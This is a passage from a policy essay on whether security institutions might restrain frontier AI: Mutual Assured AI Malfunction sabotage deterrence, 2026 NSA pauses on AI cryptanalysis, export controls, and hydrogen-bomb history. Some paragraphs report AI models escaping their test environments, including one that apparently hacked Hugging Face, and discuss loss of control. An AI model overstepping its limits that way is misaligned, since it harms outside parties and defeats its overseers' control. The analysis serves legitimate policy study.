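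Even a military that had reached all these conclusions could not limit development by itself. It could refuse to buy a model, but a company with many civilian customers would keep training larger ones. The armed forces would have to ask the president or Congress to restrict the companies. They would also have to explain why a system that is too dangerous for soldiers to use should not be built at all.

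## Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A security institution could also try to limit AI development by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. This would not require a treaty or a law restricting its own country's companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will make such threats anyway once superintelligence seems close, and that governments should turn the resulting standoff into stable deterrence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

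*The Manhattan Trap* gave the risk of attack by a rival as a reason not to race. MAIM turns that risk into a policy.

### Why a rival's project is dangerous whether it succeeds or fails

A rival that builds superintelligence and controls it can overpower everyone else, and if the rival loses control, the escaped system threatens everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state's survival is at stake in both cases, so it has reason to stop the project without knowing which would happen. Officials who disagree about loss of control can therefore support the same policy. This matters because the practitioners in the IST survey worried much more about misuse by adversaries than about humans losing control of AI.

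Supporters of MAIM worry most about an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development". They consider it the most plausible way for one state to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It is also a plausible way to lose control of AI, because AI systems would design their own successors with very little human oversight.

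A state that wants to stop such a project has to act before it is finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why with a formal comparison to nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, ignoring fixed costs, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least (1 − π)/π times the damage from retaliation, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If π is 50 percent, the prize must be at least equal to the damage. If π is 10 percent, it must be at least nine times as large, so a state whose weapons would survive an attack is fairly safe. In the model's AI race, by contrast, the follower cannot retaliate once the leader has finished, whether or not the leader controls its system.

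MAIM therefore relies on preemption instead of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The comparison helps explain the idea, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to answer an attack.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. A state that starts with the milder responses gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is willing to go further. Hendrycks and colleagues do not advocate attacks, but want the prospect of sabotage to discourage states from starting projects that others would feel compelled to stop.

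They also propose measures to keep the standoff stable. Rivals would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would learn to distinguish those projects from ordinary commercial services, so that nobody attacked a data center that only ran consumer chatbots. They would build large data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Over time, inspections would replace some of the spying.

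Another of these measures would be harder for a security institution to accept. The threat works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that a government that prefers MAIM to racing should therefore not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity for its AI projects. Harris and Harris recommended nearly the opposite for their American superintelligence project. An agency that protects its country's secrets would find it very hard to argue for leaving the most valuable ones within China's reach, especially since the weaknesses that would let China disable a model would also let it steal one.

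### Why it needs no goodwill

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop once AI showed certain hazardous capabilities. They argue that militaries want these capabilities. A cyber command, for example, would want a system that can break into well-defended networks, even though such a system would alarm safety researchers. The Pentagon's haste to obtain frontier models supports this argument. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

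Under MAIM, a general can still want such a system but must want even more to keep the enemy from having one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. These organizations would need new targets and priorities but could keep their current mission.

This route makes three of the four conditions for an institution to favor restraint easier to meet. Officials who fear domination need not believe in loss of control. The danger falls within their mission because it comes from a foreign power, and they already have instruments they can use. The fourth condition, about rivals, also changes. A rival need not agree to a limit beforehand, as long as it expects to lose whatever it builds beyond that limit.

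Threatening to sabotage a rival's project amounts to restraint only if both governments make the threat and each holds back its own developers because it believes the other's. Private companies make most decisions about AI development in the United States, so the government would still need the power to restrict those companies. A credible Chinese threat would give it a reason to seek that power.

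### When sabotage would be worth the risk

A state can decide to sabotage a rival's project when the expected loss from the project exceeds the expected loss from retaliation. The expected loss from the project is the chance that it will produce superintelligence, multiplied by how bad that would be for the state. The expected loss from retaliation is the chance that sabotage leads to war, multiplied by how bad the war would be.

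This example reuses the payoffs from the earlier one. Losing to the rival is a harm of 30, loss of control is a harm of 100, and a rival that builds superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The watching state's expected harm from a completed project is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37, of which 27 comes from the rival's success and 10 from its losing control. The example also assigns war a harm of 100, the same as loss of control. All the figures in the table are illustrative, as is the assumption that a state which detects the project later must use harsher means to stop it.

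| When the state detects the project | Chance it reaches superintelligence | Expected loss | Mildest response that could stop it | Chance of war | Expected cost of retaliation | What the rule advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before it could finish | 5% | 1.9 | Covert sabotage | 3% | 3 | Wait |
| 2 years before | 20% | 7.4 | Covert sabotage | 3% | 3 | Act |
| 1 year before | 50% | 18.5 | Open cyberattack | 10% | 10 | Act |
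| 1 month before | 90% | 33.3 | Physical attack | 40% | 40 | Hold back |

With these numbers, sabotage is worthwhile only in the middle of the project. Three years before completion, the project is too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sabotage. One month before, the danger is greatest, but the only response left is too likely to start a war. Because a threat is credible only when carrying it out would make sense, a rival that could hide its project until the last month would have little to fear.

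The rule assumes that sabotage always works. If it might fail, the state should multiply the expected loss by the chance of success before comparing it with the cost. Covert sabotage two years out would then need at least a 41 percent chance of working (3 ÷ 7.4), and a cyberattack one year out at least 54 percent (10 ÷ 18.5).

The result also depends on how much the state fears defeat. If its officials consider defeat as bad as loss of control, the loss from a completed project is 100 instead of 37. The expected loss one month out is then 90, well above the expected loss of 40 from a physical attack, so under the rule the state should attack. The institutions most afraid of falling behind would therefore make the most credible threats and also be the most likely to start a war.

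A government that wanted to continue its own project could try to lower the loss its rival expects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States convince adversaries that it would not use an AI-enabled advantage to trample them, which might be enough to avert a preventive war. If such reassurance cut the loss from defeat in the example from 30 to 10, the loss from a completed project would be 19, and the expected loss one year out would fall to 9.5, just below the loss from carrying out a cyberattack. But the "restraint" in the paper's title limits how a state uses its power and does not reduce the risk of loss of control.

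### Seeing the project

The rule depends on accurate estimates. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that what a state can most easily monitor, such as chips, data centers and computing power, is a poor guide to how close a rival is to superintelligence. Better algorithms can matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

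Overestimating and underestimating a rival's AI project are both dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In the worked example, analysts who made this mistake might estimate a 50 percent chance of superintelligence when the true figure was 5 percent. Their government would then accept a 10 percent chance of war to stop a project whose expected loss was only 1.9. An agency that missed a real project would do nothing until it was too late. Each side would also know that the other might attack on weak evidence, which gives both a reason to attack first.

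Spying can make the problem worse, because an agent who can see how far a project has advanced can often steal the work too. Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say the pursuit of superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks states would ignore each other's projects without MAIM. It is less convincing as a defense of the policy, because any mistake about a rival's project does more harm when agencies are supposed to act on what they see. Their better answer is inspections, which would reduce these mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025)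 finds that answer circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state can advance in steps so small that none justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, but companies are approaching even that gradually. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages had arguably begun, since AI coding agents already played a crucial role in building AI. It is hard to say how much of that work the agents would have to take over before a rival should treat the project as an emergency.

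The line may also come too late. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections could support earlier lines if it turned out to be faster. If a recursion lasted only a few weeks, a state would be in the last row of the table, where only a physical attack could still work.

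Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. The example shows that vague threats can deter. However, a laboratory handing a little more of its research to AI each month would be more gradual and harder to notice than a power grid failure.

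Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy in arguing against MAIM. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government planning to disable an American AI project by cyberattack would have to consider that risk. If vague threats deter cyberattacks on power grids, they may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM depends on.

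### Disabling a project

Sabotage must also do enough damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that it can for now. Frontier training requires hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into better models.

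Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst who had earlier criticized MAIM with two colleagues, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects less drastic sabotage to cause only delays, since a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

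Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI projects will become harder to sabotage over time. Better algorithms and chips reduce the need for enormous data centers, and researchers are learning to train models across many sites. An attack on one building also does not erase what engineers have learned. Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence mostly describes present conditions, so it supports MAIM much better as a temporary policy than as a permanent one.

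The RAND critics also argue that even if sabotage worked perfectly, a state might as well try to build the AI, because it would lose the project whether it gave in to the threat or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that pressed on would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that it would confirm its hostile intentions and invite harsher measures. They add that MAIM can still be useful against a state determined to race, by pushing it toward less risky methods than a recursion. These drawbacks to pressing on are real, but the largest of them comes from escalation. Drawing on deterrence theory, MIRI argues that threatening to make a project fail is relatively stable, but that when this is not enough, a state must threaten wider punishment, which is much more dangerous.

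### Whether both sides would believe the threat

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the important decision-makers "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government holds back only if it expects sabotage, and it expects sabotage only if it thinks its rival sees advanced AI as a mortal danger. A leader who considers superintelligence a fantasy, or thinks the other side does, will think the threat of sabotage is a bluff.

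Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the stakes, and that we should expect Chinese analysts to be equally alert. The IST survey gives this some support, since most respondents expected AI far beyond human level. Yet Mazarr thinks neither government is behaving as MAIM predicts. He says American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, while Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

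Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer one state total dominance. If so, the danger MAIM addresses will never quite arrive, and the more urgent problem will be a series of smaller incidents, including cases of loss of control. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more dismissive and cites MAIM as an example of hype among technologists. Supporters of MAIM can answer that norms change, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

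### Escalation

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side scrutinizes the other's AI development almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. MAIM instead requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants to make those projects and society in general more resilient. His approach resembles Frelinger and Mueller's, and neither would slow AI development.

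The risk of escalation could also grow as cyber defenses improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a well-funded project might use AI to find and fix its own security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a rival's data center because it mistakenly believed the rival was training a dangerous system there. In the worked example, this would remove the two rows that favor action, leaving a choice between doing nothing and risking war.

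But a race without deterrence may be no safer. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frightened states might attack anyway, with no agreed escalation ladder to slow them down, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on what governments would do without it. Rules for sabotage could save lives if governments would otherwise attack in a panic, but they would introduce a new danger if governments would otherwise leave each other's data centers alone, as Mazarr expects.

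### Restraint or delay

Delaney roughly estimates the chance that the threat would slow AI at all, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will take action serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39 percent, while subtracting ten would lower it to 15 percent.

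Even successful sabotage might not stop a project for long. MIRI reports that in war games on this subject, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress at a slower pace. Repeated sabotage also carries a greater risk of war than any single act. If a rival rebuilds every year and the state disables the project each time with a cyberattack that has a 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of war over five years is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If the state instead uses covert sabotage with a 3 percent chance of starting a war each time, the five-year chance is about 14 percent.

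Hendrycks and Khoja promise only delay. They hope that MAIM will hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a system based on verification, and they think the threat of sabotage would make states accept inspections and keep agreements. They do not call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. As Delaney reads the proposal, the United States and China would advance toward it slowly and together.

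A few years might be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this benefit, but they also think the standoff could make AI harder to control. Governments that expect to confront a rival may train their AI systems to seek power over it, and systems with that tendency are more likely to seek power over their owners too. States would probably do some of this training even without the standoff, so the size of the effect is unclear.

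MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other states can see factories and data centers more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities, and they would have more time to respond. An earlier line would bring MAIM much closer to a lasting limit on development. But it would also forbid many useful systems, so a military that wants better AI would have more reason to oppose it.

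### Whether any government has adopted it

There is little public sign that any government had adopted MAIM by late 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". It recommends that the United States threaten sanctions, diplomatic consequences and other responses against states that steal its models or attack its AI infrastructure. This strategy would try to end American projects' vulnerability to attack, which under MAIM helps keep the peace, and American companies could go on developing AI behind that protection.

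A defense ministry would probably find the second approach more natural. When a rival threatens something valuable, militaries usually guard it and promise retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative open to the United States. It is risky, but it leaves open the possibility of winning. Accepting MAIM would mean giving up that possibility because of a Chinese threat, which opponents could portray as surrender to blackmail. Delaney suggests that a president who wanted to slow down might avoid this charge by citing America's own concerns about safety.

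Governments may have secret plans to sabotage foreign AI projects, since preparing such plans is part of their agencies' work. A state could use these plans to help stop a rival's project, but they cannot deter the rival from starting one unless the rival knows about them.

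## How US agencies have already restricted frontier AI work

A government can slow its own companies' AI work without sabotage, by asking them to stop. In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked the leading American developers to pause research into finding weaknesses in encryption. The NSA's two jobs conflict in this field, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones.

### What the companies found

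Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. The web relies mostly on two families of these methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so governments have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

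During 2026, AI models became good at cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break encryption. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results that researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who welcomed the timing because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods and could discard weak ones before relying on them.

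*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), describes more serious findings that companies shared privately with the government. In talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

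### What the NSA asked for

The request became public on December 3, when the New York Times reported it. According to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to halt this research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had also paused. The report, which Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources, who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research had effectively stopped in November.

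The government and the companies also issued public statements that week. On December 2 the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. The same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also included instructions to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used on websites.

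On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They argued that testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release gives defenders time, and they did not announce a pause.

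The NSA was also considering three lasting rules, according to Geo News:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial models.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

The agency had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Compulsory clearances would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case".

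### Where the accounts differ

Reuters' sources said all three companies complied with the request to pause, but VandeHei said it was unclear whether all of them did. He also said the request came from the Trump administration, after the findings had "spooked the NSA", rather than from the agency itself.

The dates conflict too. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, places the order in the week of the December 2 warning but also reports that Anthropic stopped in October. The earlier date is more plausible because it fits both the Times and Reuters accounts. But Anthropic published new research on lattices, the mathematics behind leading post-quantum methods, on November 30, during its reported pause. It may have finished that research before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in use.

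There is fairly good evidence that the request was made, although the reports may share sources. It is much less certain how completely the companies stopped, and "pause" could mean anything from halting all work to continuing with a smaller team and new supervisors.

### Whether a pause protects encryption

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that a code becomes trustworthy by surviving serious attempts to break it, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). If Americans stop looking, an adversary can still find the same weakness, and the defenders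 will learn of it later. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument can be judged on its merits.

Castro (2026) warns in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A clearance requirement would also be hard on the companies' many foreign experts, some of whom could lose access to their own work.

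The reported dates partly support this objection. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in cryptanalysis is the same, the pause has used up about two-thirds of it. If Anthropic had found the cryptographic weaknesses by the end of October, a Chinese laboratory 90 days behind would find them by the end of January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will probably take longer. On these assumptions, the Chinese laboratory would have the attack before the defenses were ready, so an early warning would help more than trying to contain the discovery.

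But the 90-day figure refers to models in general, and a rival's mathematicians may not look in the same place. Goldwasser's argument also does not fully answer one reason the NSA had to slow the work. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. That fear is a reasonable case for waiting until defenders have upgraded before turning a known weakness into a working attack, since spies cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. It is a weaker case for delaying the search for weaknesses, because defenders need to know which methods to replace.

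Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure works because a flaw in a cipher does no harm until someone uses it. A frontier model could escape from its developer and do harm during testing, before the developer had disclosed anything. Her argument is therefore little help in deciding whether to limit building such models, although her point about foreign laboratories applies there too.

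### Reviews of unreleased models

The cryptography request may be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them. He adds that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name the models, explain what was wrong with them, or attribute the decisions to the NSA in particular.

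"Rejected" could mean that officials kept a model off the market or only that they declined it for government use. If they blocked releases, they went beyond Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary testing but not licensing. They would have had to rely on informal pressure, which they can apply in many ways to companies that want federal contracts and need permission to sell abroad.

Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that the government had no independent means of testing AI. VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA now has some. He describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous behavior. He thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's decision to put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence task force.

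Blocking a release is only a limit on access, since the developer can still use the model internally and train a stronger one.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release because of its hacking abilities, and then released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. The Trump administration responded in June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both, as Miotti recounts.

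The restriction on foreigners therefore cut off Americans' access to the models too. Export controls can apply to foreign nationals living in the United States as well as to customers abroad, and companies that run online services usually do not know their users' citizenship. Anthropic probably could not separate permitted users from forbidden ones quickly enough to keep the service running.

The public regained access to this family of models after the interruption, and by November Anthropic had released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2. It is unclear from the release whether the government withdrew its controls, narrowed them or licensed particular users. Miotti considers such measures far too weak because they treat AI as a cyberweapon rather than as something that could escape human control.

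The episode shows how quickly the government can interrupt an AI service. But the controls restricted who could use Mythos and Fable 5 and did not forbid Anthropic from building a more capable successor.

### The response to models that escaped their tests

In July and August 2026, AI models acted outside the limits of their tests in several incidents. In one, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents were much closer to loss of control than anything in the cryptography case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the breaches led some government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

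There is little public evidence of a matching response from the security agencies or the congressional committees that oversee them. In June, before the incidents, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that serious AI-enabled attacks were months away. They advised organizations to test their defenses under pressure and to use AI deliberately to strengthen them, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. That advice remains useful against an escaped model, but it puts the burden on the possible victims and encourages them to adopt more AI.

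Within about half a year, American agencies faced models that could help break encryption and models that had escaped their test environments. As far as is known, they asked for a halt only over the encryption risk. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the secret rejections that VandeHei reports may have resulted from the escapes, and officials may have trusted the companies to fix their own test environments. A flaw in encryption also directly threatens military communications, which a break-in at Hugging Face does not. Still, if fear of losing control of AI had been driving agencies toward restraint, we would expect to have seen signs of it in the summer of 2026.

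### Slowing the work or taking it over

| Measure | Apparent motive | Kind of limit | Whether the state keeps the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in cryptography research | Protecting secrets and infrastructure | Limit on use of existing models and on access to findings | Yes, if a small team continues with the NSA |
| Proposed cryptography rules | The same | Limit on access and use | Yes, with a first look for the NSA |
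| Rejection or delay of unreleased models | Not disclosed | Limit on access, if officials block only the release | Probably, where the NSA has tested the model |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable 5 | Keeping hacking ability from foreigners | Limit on access | The controls did not bar American agencies |

The pause comes closest to limiting development, because it stopped American researchers from creating new knowledge, not just sharing it. But the companies could still train larger models, which would probably be better at mathematics and therefore at cryptanalysis. None of the four measures is restraint by the definition used here.

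On one reading of the record, agencies can and will slow AI work when it threatens their mission. The pause supports this reading because the NSA reportedly obtained it without a new law or any promise from China to stop as well, and under an administration that had put speed first in its January strategy for the Pentagon. A rival's restraint may therefore matter less when the rival could steal the results of the research, since an agency can then see its own side's progress as a danger.

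The other reading is that the agencies are restricting everyone else while securing first access for themselves. The small team and the first look both fit this reading, and the NSA has given no sign of stopping its own code-breaking research. Wheatley reports that Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

The NSA's public warning counts against the most cynical version of that reading. If the agency cared only about exploiting the weaknesses, it would have kept quiet. Instead, it urged a faster switch to stronger encryption, and did so sooner than even the companies had expected. In the meantime, it could still benefit from systems that are slow to upgrade and from old messages it has already intercepted.

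The two readings are compatible, since the NSA seems to have both slowed the companies and tried to keep the capability within its reach. Doing both makes sense when the danger depends on who holds the knowledge. If officials treated a dangerous frontier model the same way, they would move the work into a secure building, give the researchers clearances and continue, much as Harris and Harris proposed in their plan for an American superintelligence project. That could keep the model from China, but it would not make the model easier to control. The cryptography case is therefore good evidence that a security agency can obtain a pause, but poor evidence that it would ask for one because it feared loss of control.

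The same concerns about secrecy could by themselves lead an agency to go further and support limits on what developers may train. Officials can classify a mathematical finding, but a sufficiently capable model could find the weakness again for anyone who asked. The proposed limits on commercial users respond to this problem, but they depend on safeguards that hold. If the safeguards kept failing, or if models with freely downloadable weights acquired the same ability, limiting training would be the only way left to prevent rediscovery.

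### Limits that the public cannot see

The talks about encryption stayed secret for months. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden reviews to "a secret regulatory regime", but he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) is much more critical. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the private discoveries are sworn to secrecy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. This left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information.

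With little confirmed information, rumors spread. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, passed on a report that researchers had broken a widely used elliptic curve, while Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, insisted that people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by December 5 an American official felt the need to say that "people don't need to hoard food". Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and take important systems offline.

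Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did and kept them secret for spying, earlier disclosure could have given the public years to prepare instead of months. There is no public evidence that it knew. The government has a procedure for deciding when to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. An agency that finds such weaknesses has a stake in whether they are disclosed, and outsiders cannot check its decision.

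Some secrecy is justified, because even confirming that a weakness exists shows an adversary where to look. This is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. But without revealing any mathematics, the government could publish the rules for a pause, the name of the official who can order one, and the number of models it has rejected. A quiet request that a company obeys is much harder to debate in Congress or challenge in court than a formal order, and its critics cannot tell whether officials used it to protect the public, protect an intelligence source or favor one company over another.

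Secrecy also limits how much such a pause could ease the trust dilemma between rivals. A pause that Washington concealed could not reassure Chinese officials that the United States was holding back. The reasons that emerged in December included keeping the results from China, which gave those officials little cause to hold back too.

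## When armed forces accepted limits on their own weapons

The pause in cryptography research applied to companies, not to the NSA. A military institution that favored restraint on frontier AI would have to give up something it wanted for itself. The best evidence on when militaries do this comes from nuclear weapons, because the US government has declassified much of what its military chiefs wrote in private. Giving up weapons of doubtful military value, such as the biological weapons the United States renounced in 1969, is a much easier test.

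### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons, then had to decide whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "super". This weapon uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger.

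The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They objected that a bomb with no upper limit on its power would inevitably kill civilians in vast numbers, whatever its target. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Nor did they oppose nuclear weapons in general, since in the same report they called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and looked for ways to produce more bomb material.

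The advisers disagreed about the terms on which the United States should hold back. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

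On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to, and that an American decision to hold back would not stop others. In their view, military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections.

The two groups also judged the weapon's efficiency differently. The advisers expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power (100^⅔ ≈ 22 and 1,000^⅔ = 100). The advisers were therefore unsure whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. The Chiefs expected it would, at least at the highest yields.

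The Chiefs' memorandum did not discuss Fermi and Rabi's proposal. It considered what would happen if the United States held back alone, but not what would happen if both sides did. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is the outcome that makes holding back attractive. The Chiefs might have rejected a joint pledge anyway, but they gave no reasons against one.

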